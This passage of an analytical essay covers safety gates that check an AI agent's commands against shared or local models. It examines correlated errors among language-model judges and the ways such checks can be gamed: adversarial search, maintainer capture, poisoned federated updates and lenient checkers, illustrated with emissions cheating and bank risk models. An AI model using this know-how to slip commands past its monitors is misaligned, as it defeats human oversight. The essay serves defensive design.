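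Asking members for probabilities instead of verdicts also helps. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* finds that the kinds of requirement that force a group's yes-or-no judgments to follow one member only require its probabilities to be an average of the members' probabilities. The contradiction can still return if the gate rounds each averaged probability to yes or no.

### Programs written separately

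Engineers faced the question of independence long before anyone proposed panels of AI models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether the versions fail independently.

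Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. The researchers compared its output with that of a program they had already tested on several million cases.

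The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and the same Irvine program failed in all 323 cases.

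The two universities had not shared any code. Several students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain the shared errors. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

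Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper studied one small problem, with mostly inexperienced programmers, and drew the fairly modest conclusion that calculations that assume independent failures may overstate reliability. It did not conclude that voting is useless. The subject is topical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with large numbers of them.

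### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have a more obvious reason to share errors, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

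Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. With φ = 0.391, they were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. The "correct" answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

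*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not identify which one. A veto reduces this problem because one model that recognizes a harmful action is enough to stop it, but a false alarm from any model also stops a harmless action.

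Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. This can happen in more than one way. If the number of wrong models is always odd, and the four possible combinations are equally likely, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If the number is always even, and its four combinations are equally likely, the three are never all wrong together.

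In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. In a safety check, no vote or veto can stop a harmful action that every model passes, so the share of harmful actions that all the models pass is the lowest false-pass rate that combining them can achieve. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models.

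Choosing members from different model families sounds like an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of harmful actions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they read 15 models' judgments from the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from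 the same family (9.8%). With a second way of reading the activity, it was higher for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. The gate would ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "the load will exceed the limit" and "the load will not exceed the limit". If two models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But the check cannot distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right, so it can reveal shared errors in a panel but cannot rule them out.

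### Forecasts of epidemics and climate

Panels have a better record in forecasting. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from dozens of research groups every week and combined them. *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021 and found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Only two thirds of the 27 individual models did better than a simple baseline. In the summer of 2020, the hub switched from the mean of the forecasts to the median, so a few extreme predictions could no longer distort the result much.

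The hub had advantages that a safety gate lacks. Some groups predicted too many deaths and others too few, so their errors partly cancelled out, and everyone could compare the forecasts with the real figures within weeks. Combining the forecasts helped much less when the groups faced the same surprise. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that ranges meant to contain the true number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time while major waves were growing.

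Climate models are closer to the world models in this kind of check, because they calculate what would happen under conditions nobody has observed. They are also related to one another, because research centres borrow each other's code and some submit several versions of one model. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that an ensemble of 24 models contained only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

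Climate researchers often gave every model in an ensemble equal weight. This worked badly for CMIP6, the international ensemble behind the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its models predicted from 1.8 to 5.6°C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC, which also considered several other kinds of evidence, judged a value above 5°C very unlikely. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, warned that a plain average of all the models would overstate future warming. The IPCC had instead adjusted its projections using observed warming and other evidence.

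A grid panel could adjust its weights in the same way, but meter readings would provide little evidence about rare failures, which is also a problem for the Gaia Network's scores. The panel should also count related models as one group. Otherwise, three of five members that use the same model of the high-voltage network could outvote the other two, even though their verdicts are not independent.

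### A pool of locally trained verifiers

*FedVP* (Li and Chen, November 2026) applies the panel idea to federated learning, so that organizations can learn from each other's records without merging their models. It treats five medical question-answering datasets as if each belonged to a separate owner with its own language model. Each owner's model writes eight answers to every training question, and the owner marks them right or wrong. The owner then trains a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

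The owners share their trained verifiers but not their records. When any owner's language model writes eight answers to a new question, all five verifiers score them, and the system chooses the answer with the highest average score. The verifiers can have different designs because nobody averages their weights.

Li and Chen tested the pool with two language models, using the average accuracy over the five datasets:

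| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no verifier | 54.80% | 67.80% |
| Best result from ordinary federated training | 72.24% | 70.01% |
| Most common of eight answers | 69.56% | 73.05% |
| Five verifiers without local training | 61.65% | 72.30% |
| Best single locally trained verifier | 72.73% | 74.94% |
| Pool of five locally trained verifiers | 73.70% | 75.80% |

The pool beat ordinary federated training by 1.5 and 5.8 percentage points. Some of that advantage comes from having eight answers to choose from, since with Qwen, taking the most common answer was enough to beat federated training. Without local training, the five verifiers did worse than taking the most common answer. Pooling the verifiers added about one point over the best single one.

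The rule for combining scores hardly mattered. Averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds, taking the highest single score and taking a majority vote all gave results within about a point of each other. Using verifiers of different designs, instead of five copies of one design trained on different records, didn't help much either. That fits the findings of Gorbett and colleagues, though four of the five differently designed verifiers were built on versions of LLaMA 3. The fifth was a Qwen model, and removing it hurt the pool's results with LLaMA more than removing any other. It was also the best single verifier in that test, so its different origin may not be the reason.

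FedVP is not yet a gate, because it always chooses one of the eight answers, even if all of them are wrong. Li and Chen also did not measure false passes or false blocks. To work as a gate, FedVP would need to reject any answer that scores below a set minimum, and it would need to be tested for how often all five verifiers approve the same harmful answer.

A single verifier trained to imitate the pool performed about as well. Using it cuts the evaluations per answer from five to one, but the gate can then no longer use disagreement among the five verifiers, which may be the best sign that a person should look at the case.

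### What independence requires

Suppose the operator, the neighbour and the regulator run programs from three different companies but load line ratings from the same file. If the file gives line 12 a rating that is 20% too high, all three will pass the same overload. A fourth program that uses the same file would not help, but one that estimates the line's limit from its measured temperature might, because it could be right when the file is wrong.

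Models that use different data can still fail together if they all use the same method. Three programs that all leave out voltage will miss the same voltage collapse, however carefully each owner checks the inputs. Different maintainers matter too, because a team that misunderstands a protection setting will repeat the mistake in every model it maintains. Separate maintainers may still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did, so it is also necessary to look for mistakes they might share. Hardware designers already look for ways all the copies of a part could fail at once, and change the design to remove them.

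Replacing a good model with a poor one for the sake of diversity may lower the correlation but still raise the number of joint misses, as the formula from Gorbett and colleagues implies.

Operators can test a panel by giving it actions known to be harmful and counting how many all its members approve. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, the panel would have to catch all of about 3,000 such actions. Confirming the 0.001% rate in the five-model example would take about 300,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that life-critical software must fail so rarely that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently. Operators should therefore assume a shared failure rate at least as high as the lowest rate their tests can rule out, and limit the agent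 so that the damage is tolerable when every member is wrong.

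## How central and local models can be manipulated

Testing a panel with actions known to be harmful measures how often all its members make the same mistake by accident. Someone who wants a harmful command approved can also search for such a mistake, or cause one. There are four main routes, and each threatens some arrangements more than others:

- Optimizing against a fixed model: the manipulator leaves the model alone and looks for harmful actions that it passes. A single model is the most exposed, because one discovery works everywhere. A merged model that every party uses has the same weakness.
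- Capturing the maintainer: the manipulator bribes, pressures or hacks whoever can change the model. With a single model this affects every check, but with local models it affects only the checks that go to the captured one.
- Corrupting contributions: a party sends false updates to a merged model. A member of a joined simulation can do something similar by sending the others false values.
- Keeping or choosing a lenient model: a party that profits from approvals keeps a model that underestimates harm, or picks the most permissive of several. This mainly threatens routed checks.

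A panel in which any member can veto an action is the hardest to manipulate into approving a harmful one, because the manipulator has to fool or corrupt every member. But a single dishonest member can also block harmless actions. AI checks of this kind are too new to have a long record of abuse, so the best evidence comes from car testing, experiments on federated learning, and banking.

### Cars built to pass the test

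Before a new type of car goes on sale, it must pass an emissions test on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds. The test is a single shared model, because regulators treat its result as a prediction of what the car will emit on the road. The sequence is public and the same for everyone, so the results are comparable, but carmakers also know exactly which conditions count.

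Volkswagen exploited this in diesel cars sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. The cars' software compared steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure with the pattern of the official test. If they matched, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise, it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. The laboratory measurements were correct, but the engines hardly ever ran on the road as they did in the test.

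Measurements taken outside the test exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The council had expected American diesels to be clean. In the results, published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before it admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015.

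Carmakers also found legal ways to lower their results in Europe's old carbon dioxide test, which lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and the air conditioning off. They could prepare the test car carefully and then declare a value up to 4% below the one measured. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2018 update) compared official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. Real-world emissions were about 8% above the official figures for cars new in 2001 and about 39% above them for cars new in 2017. Part of the growth in this gap came from equipment that saves more fuel in the test than on the road, such as systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still. But the test had hardly changed, so most of the growth must have come from cars and testing practices that fitted it more and more closely.

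A longer and faster test replaced it between 2017 and 2018, with tighter rules on how to prepare the car. The gap shrank but did not close:

| Test | Cars | Source of real-world figures | Emissions above official value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | new in 2001 | drivers' and fleets' fuel records | about 8% |
| Old | new in 2017 | drivers' and fleets' fuel records | about 39% |
| New | new in 2018 | German drivers' fuel records | about 8% |
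| New | new in 2022 | German drivers' fuel records | about 14% |
| New | petrol cars new in 2021 | meters built into the cars | 23.7% |
| New | diesel cars new in 2021 | meters built into the cars | 18.1% |

The ICCT compiled the drivers' records, and the European Commission published the meter readings in 2024. The two datasets cover different drivers, so the 14% and the 23.7% are not directly comparable. Within the German records, the gap nearly doubled in four years, which suggests that carmakers had started to learn how to do well on the new test too. Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting about three and a half times their official value according to the built-in meters, because the test assumed that people would drive on electricity much more often than they did. The EU began lowering the assumed share of electric driving in 2025.

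Replacing a model makes earlier discoveries less useful, but people immediately start optimizing against the new one. Keeping a model secret also helps only for a while, since every pass or refusal reveals something about it. The fuel meters built into cars are a more lasting remedy because they measure what the test is supposed to predict. A carmaker can honestly lower their readings only by making cars that burn less fuel. People can also fool learned world models used as checks, as shown by the attacks that Wang and colleagues review.

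### Pressure on the maintainer

Someone who can get a model changed does not need to find a way around it. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU was preparing to add a road test for nitrogen oxides to the laboratory test. In October 2015, a committee of national experts voted to let diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road at first, and 1.5 times from 2020, although the Commission had proposed stricter figures. With a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the first allowance permitted 168. There were good reasons for some allowance, since portable equipment is less precise and carmakers needed time to redesign their engines. No bribery was needed, but one vote loosened the check for every new diesel model in the EU. The maintainer of a single model is worth lobbying because one decision can have such a wide effect.

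Manipulating a local maintainer gains an attacker less but is often easier. Local maintainers may depend on the companies they check for information, jobs or fees, and they may want their country's leading company to do well. European banking offers a comparison. In November 2014, the largest banks in the euro area moved from national supervisors to the European Central Bank (ECB), while smaller banks stayed under national supervision. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that banks supervised by the ECB had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks still under national supervisors. National supervisors had been more lenient with larger banks, and the move removed that advantage.

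However, the same study found that the banks' risk models contained less information about their borrowers under central supervision. A distant maintainer that is harder to influence may also push everyone towards standard answers and lose some of the local knowledge that justified exceptions. For example, a national grid operator that no regional company can pressure might also ignore a regional engineer's correct warning about line 12.

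### False contributions to a merged model

Suppose five utilities with equal numbers of records use federated averaging to estimate one weight, the share of a line's power that moves to its neighbour when the line opens. Four honest utilities send 0.34, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.37. If the fifth sends −1.42, it alone brings the average to exactly zero, and the merged model predicts that opening a line shifts no power to its neighbour.

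Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two such rules. The median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here, the median of the five values is 0.35. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves 0.34, 0.35 and 0.36, so the trimmed mean is also 0.35. Both are close to the honest average of 0.355.

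This works because the honest values are close together and the false one stands out. If the utilities' networks differ, the honest values might be 0.10, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.60, and the liar could send 0.10, the same value as one of the honest parties.

| Honest values | False value | Honest average | Average of all five | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37 | −1.42 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
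| 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.363 | 0.31 | 0.283 | 0.20 |

In the second case, both robust rules do worse than the plain average. The median does worst because the honest values have a wide gap in the middle, and one extra low value moves the median across it. Suppose opening a line would add this weight times 50 percentage points to the load on a neighbouring line, now at 85% of its rating. If the honest average is right for that line, the load will rise to 103%, but a model that uses the median predicts 95% and passes the command.

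Robust aggregation rules can also discard accurate updates from honest participants. If nine utilities have never seen a certain switching operation cause an overload and a tenth has seen it happen several times, the tenth sends an unusual update. A trimmed mean leaves that update out, even though it may come from the only utility with experience of the danger.

### What no aggregation rule can do

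Better statistics cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose eight of ten utilities report 0.30 and two report 0.50. Assume that at most two reports are false, and that the server cannot determine whether any are. The average of the honest reports is 0.30 if the two high ones are false and 0.34 if all ten are honest. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.02 in one of them.

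The 0.02 is half the product of the share of possible liars (0.2) and the distance between the two groups (0.2). If the honest groups were five times as far apart, the unavoidable error would be five times as large. If all honest parties were certain to send the same value, the server could recognize the liars at once. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a similar lower bound for training in general. No aggregation rule can guarantee an error below a certain level, however many rounds of training are run. That level rises with the share of liars and with the differences between honest parties.

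The bound applies to a server that sees only the updates. Outside evidence, such as an inspector's visit to the two utilities that sent 0.50, could show whether they are lying. Grouping similar utilities also helps, because honest updates vary less within each group, which makes false ones easier to detect. But the groups are smaller, so one liar makes up a larger share of its group. The server also needs to know the groups before liars can influence them.

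### Laboratory attacks and real deployments

Published attacks can look severe. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) tested image-recognition models trained with robust aggregation. Malicious participants, who made up a fifth of the total, cut one model's accuracy by 50% by sending updates that stayed within the normal range of variation. Tao and colleagues also assumed that a fifth of participants were malicious in their test of merged language models.

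Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked how realistic such numbers are. In a service that trains on a hundred million phones, an attacker with a fifth of them would have to keep control of 20 million phones throughout the training. They argue that even 0.1% is a generous assumption for that setting. At such levels, attacks had little effect on the model's accuracy, even with a simple defence that needs little computation, such as a limit on the size of each update.

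That is reassuring for phones, but a federation of utilities is much smaller. If it has ten members, one dishonest member is 10% of the participants, and two are the fifth that the laboratory attacks assumed, so that share is plausible for a small federation. The attacks also assumed anonymity, which is implausible here because ten utilities know each other, sign contracts and can send auditors, none of which is possible with a hundred million phones.

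Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of this kind of damage. A saboteur who wants one type of command to pass the check would prefer a merged model that works well on everything else, because people are less likely to investigate a model that seems to be working.

### Banks that keep their own risk models

Banks have maintained local models under shared rules for about two decades. A bank needs capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans. International standards from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, require capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones. The first standard used a single, crude model that gave every corporate loan in good standing a weight of 100%, so a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. The second standard, proposed in 2004, let approved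 banks calculate the weights from their own estimates, including each borrower's probability of default.

When a bank estimates a lower default probability for a loan, the loan gets a lower risk weight and the bank needs less capital. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives an example in which reducing the default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the weight of a typical loan from 90% to 75%. If the capital requirement is 8%, a $100 million loan then needs $6.0 million of capital instead of $7.2 million. The bank's own model is used to check its lending, and the bank profits when that model underestimates risk.

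*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks, which moved their loans to the new system in stages. A firm could therefore have two loans from the same bank, one under the bank's own model and one still under the standard weights. Since the borrower and the lender were the same, differences between the loans could not come from the firm's general condition or the bank's general caution. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans where their estimates determined the capital they had to hold, yet those loans defaulted more often.

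In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 5 to 10 unpredicted defaults for every 1,000 loans. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it, but left it out of the figures they gave regulators. Ordinary optimism would not explain both the low estimates and the higher interest. The underreporting was stronger at banks that had more to gain from it. Large banks, which could afford to build models, needed less capital and took business from smaller banks that stayed with the standard weights.

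Plosser and Santos instead compared different banks' estimates for the same loan. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each has to report its own estimate of the borrower's default probability to supervisors. The data covered 14,870 such loans to 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013, with estimates from 15 large banks. For each loan in each quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median. The probability that a company defaults does not depend on who lent to it, so honest estimates should differ only by chance or because the banks have different information.

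Some banks' risk estimates were consistently low and others' were consistently high. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Their estimates were lower by an average of 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point that their main capital ratio was lower. Over whole portfolios, the difference in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

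There could be innocent explanations, and Plosser and Santos tested several:

- Banks with little capital may simply be less cautious by nature. But the pattern also appeared within a single bank over time, as its capital rose and fell.
- Such banks may pick only the loans they consider unusually safe. But the pattern held after adjusting for how many of the available loans a bank joined, and it was stronger for banks that had arranged the loan themselves and had little choice about joining.
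- They may be bad at modelling. But poor skill should produce errors in both directions.

The pattern was also strongest for large loans, risky borrowers and unlisted companies, where a low estimate saves the most capital or is hardest to disprove. The estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks were apparently setting prices with information that was not in their reported estimates.

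The comparison shows bias relative to other banks, not to actual defaults, and an average of only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on each loan. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, looked at nine large US banks and also found very different estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute disagreement between lenders partly to their credit models and private information as well as to their incentives. Much of the variation may therefore be honest. The German study is stronger evidence of manipulation because it compares the estimates with what borrowers later did.

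A local operator that checks an AI agent's commands would be in much the same position as these banks if it earned money from the commands that passed. Without falsifying anything, it could choose between two defensible line ratings or leave a bad winter out of the data, and each choice would look reasonable on its own. Where the rules allow a choice of checker, it would not need to change a model at all. Carmakers can apply for approval in any EU country, and approval in one is valid in all, which gives national authorities a reason not to be the strictest.

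### A floor under the local models

Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than complicated ones. Regulators chose a compromise, called the output floor, as part of a reform that the Basel Committee completed in 2017. Banks may keep their own models, but their risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the amount that the standard weights would give. In symbols, if U is the result from the bank's approved methods and S is the result from the standard weights, the bank must use

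max(U, 0.725 × S).

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) goes through the Basel Committee's own example. A bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The floor is 101.5, so the bank has to use that figure. With a requirement of 8%, it needs capital of 8.12, compared with 6.08 under its own models and 11.2 under the standard weights. The bank still gains from having models, but however lenient they are, they can't bring its required capital below 8.12.

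The floor limits the damage from a lenient model but doesn't detect leniency. Suppose an unbiased model would have given this bank 120. The bank could lower its estimates until the result fell to 101.5, cutting its required capital by about 15% without triggering the floor. The floor also applies to the bank's total, not to each type of risk, so cautious figures in one part of the business can mask an underestimate in another.

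A binding floor also makes the bank's capital requirement depend only on the standard weights, so replacing a safe borrower with a riskier one in the same category does not raise it. This brings back the original problem with a single known model, because banks can again look for loans that are riskier than their standard weight suggests.

Critics of the floor mostly object to the equivalent of false blocks in a safety check. Most European companies have no credit rating, and the standard weights treat many of them alike, so a bank that lends to safe unrated companies must hold capital against risks that it says do not exist. Until the end of 2032, an EU exception lets banks count an unrated company at 65% instead of the usual 100% in the floor calculation if its estimated default probability is at most 0.5%. A loan of €100 to such a company adds about €47 to the floor instead of €72.50.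 But the exception depends on the bank's own estimate of default, so it gives the local model some influence over a rule meant to limit that influence.

Arnal and Lannoo say the European Banking Federation wants to prolong such exceptions, apply the floor only to whole banking groups, make it more sensitive to risk and, less emphatically, lower it from 72.5%. Walker (2025) reported in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the full floor would raise EU banks' risk charges by 8% on average by 2033. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the sector as a whole needs little extra capital, and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending.

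A more fundamental objection is that regulators can repair the models directly. From 2016 to 2021, the ECB reviewed banks' internal models in a project called TRIM. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or around 12% for the models it covered. Alexander (2026) reports in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* that a deputy at the ACPR, France's banking regulator, argues that this review and other repairs have already dealt with the unjustified variation. Arnal and Lannoo say that considerable variation remained, but the detailed measurements they cite come from earlier Basel Committee studies. In one, 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans, and 22 would have had capital ratios within one percentage point of 10%, with outliers up to two points away. Repeating that exercise with today's models would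 help to settle the dispute.

The 12% also shows how much leniency or error a thorough audit can find in models that supervisors had already approved. But the audit took years, and banks keep changing their models. Regulators can apply a floor without knowing how a model works, so it is useful for models too complicated to audit fully.

As of late 2026, the floor in the EU is 55%. It will rise to 72.5% in 2030, though some exceptions could last until the end of 2036. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports that the UK published its final rules in January 2026. The UK will apply them from January 2027. In March 2026, US regulators proposed abolishing most internal models for credit and operational risk at the largest banks, which would leave little for a general floor to constrain. US banks would keep their models for trading risks, where the standard calculation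 could sometimes serve as an upper limit instead of a lower one.

The EU's floor may soon change. In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (July 2026), the European Commission promised proposals on the floor and its temporary exceptions. Berrigan (2026), the Commission's director-general for financial services, said the legislation would follow in the first quarter of 2027. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, reported that France's regulator wants permanent changes but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist them. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033 of the options under discussion. The floor limits the effect of lenient local models by creating a central rule, but this gives banks a strong reason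 to put pressure on the people who maintain that rule.

### One large target or many small ones

Manipulating a single central model is usually harder than manipulating a local one, but the gains are larger. Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests took engineering work and years of concealment, but it worked in millions of cars. A bank can understate its default estimates with a few favorable choices of data, but it gains only on its own loans.

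A rough calculation shows how these two considerations trade off. Suppose 50 regions either share one well-guarded model, which has a 1% chance of being manipulated each year, or each keep a weaker model of their own, which has a 5% chance. Assume that the local models are manipulated independently of one another.

| | One shared model | Fifty local models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of regions affected per year | 0.5 | 2.5 |
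| Chance that at least one region is affected | 1% | 92% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected | 1% | about 0.02% |

If harm adds up over regions, the shared model is five times better. But regions in trouble depend on their neighbours for emergency power and repair crews, so 50 simultaneous failures may be far worse than 50 separate ones. If harm grows with the square of the number of regions affected, average harm is 25 units a year with the shared model and about 8.6 with the local models, so the local models are better. The choice therefore depends on how steeply harm rises when many regions fail together, which differs, for example, between power grids and customer service.

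Federation loses its advantage if all 50 regions buy the same program from one supplier, or if an agent can choose which of the 50 models checks its command. A directory prevents the agent from choosing, but whoever maintains the directory becomes another target for capture.

Outsiders may also catch manipulation more easily when there is one public model. West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating with three cars and portable equipment, since anyone can buy a car and compare its emissions with the published limit. Plosser and Santos needed confidential data from supervisors to compare the risk reported by 15 banks, and they were not allowed to name the banks that reported too little.

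## What no model covers

A model that nobody has manipulated can still lack the facts that a check needs. Such gaps arise in four ways:

- Unmodelled domain: no party's model includes the hospital's backup generator.
- Seam: a line crosses a border, and each region's operator assumes that the other one models it.
- Stale model: a line's rating was right until a repair last year lowered it, and nobody has updated the model.
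- Lost local case: a general model predicts that hospital generators start when the supply fails. Nearly all of them do, but this one does not.

Sea charts have had all four problems. Each coastal state is normally responsible for charting its own waters, and the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) sets common rules, so the world's charts form a federation of local models. Navigators check a planned route against the charts much as a gate would check a command.

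### Waters that nobody has surveyed

By April 2026, surveys had mapped 28.7% of the world's ocean floor, according to IHO's *Global seabed mapping reaches new milestone as five million square kilometres added* (2026). That is about 104 million square kilometres, including almost five million from the past year. At that rate, mapping the rest would take more than 50 years. About a quarter of shallow water, where ships run aground, has been mapped. These figures come from a scientific mapping project, and surveys for navigation often have to meet stricter standards.

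Seabed mapping is progressing unevenly. Hydro International's *Record-breaking five million square kilometres of seabed mapped last year* (2026) reports that the mapped share of the seabed in and around the Persian Gulf rose from 6.4% to 20.5% in a year. But in a submission to the United Nations, the IHO said that fewer than two thirds of the states that have ratified SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, have arrangements for adequate surveying and charting. Another state can sometimes do this work. For example, the UK's hydrographic office, UKHO, has signed an agreement formalizing its role as the primary charting authority for Kiribati, a Pacific island state.

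Federation makes this kind of gap more likely, because a domain without an able and willing maintainer gets no model. A single maintainer can be required to cover everything, but it may fill the gap with a guess. Users notice a gap most easily if it is marked in the model. Electronic charts show a grade for the quality of the survey data in each area, so a navigator can see where the depths are doubtful. A network model that represents a hospital as a few megawatts of demand has no similar mark to show that the generator is left out.

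### Two charts of the same water

There can be a strip between two models that neither covers, but charting authorities have had more trouble with strips that two countries chart differently. The International Hydrographic Organization's rules allow only one chart of a given type to contain data for any one place, apart from a five-metre buffer at national boundaries. According to Maritime Professional's *Great Lakes*, the United States and Canada removed their overlaps on the Great Lakes in February 2013, so that only one country's electronic chart covers each area at a given scale.

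Other overlaps persist because the neighbours disagree about who owns the water. IHO (2018) records a vote on a resolution that asks states to remove dangerous overlaps within a year of learning about them. Of the 55 states that replied, 54 were in favour. South Korea voted yes but said overlaps were inevitable for the time being where countries had not settled their maritime boundaries. Greece voted no. It argued that the real cause was countries charting waters outside their jurisdiction, where they could not keep the charts up to date, and that a new resolution would not change this.

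The International Centre for Electronic Navigational Charts (IC-ENC), which checks and distributes charts for many national offices, tests each new chart for overlaps and grades how much the overlapping charts differ. If a wreck appears on only one of them, IC-ENC could grade the difference "high", and the two offices must then correct it. But IC-ENC does not rule on jurisdiction, so it will still distribute an overlapping chart as a last resort if the producer insists (IC-ENC, 2022).

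Bridge equipment on ships used to display both charts at once, which could produce a confusing mixture. Newer software displays only one, but IC-ENC notes that there is no defined criterion for choosing it. This makes the display tidier but the disagreement harder to see. A gate that finds two models covering the same line should not silently choose between them. It could apply whichever model is more cautious and report the conflict to both maintainers.

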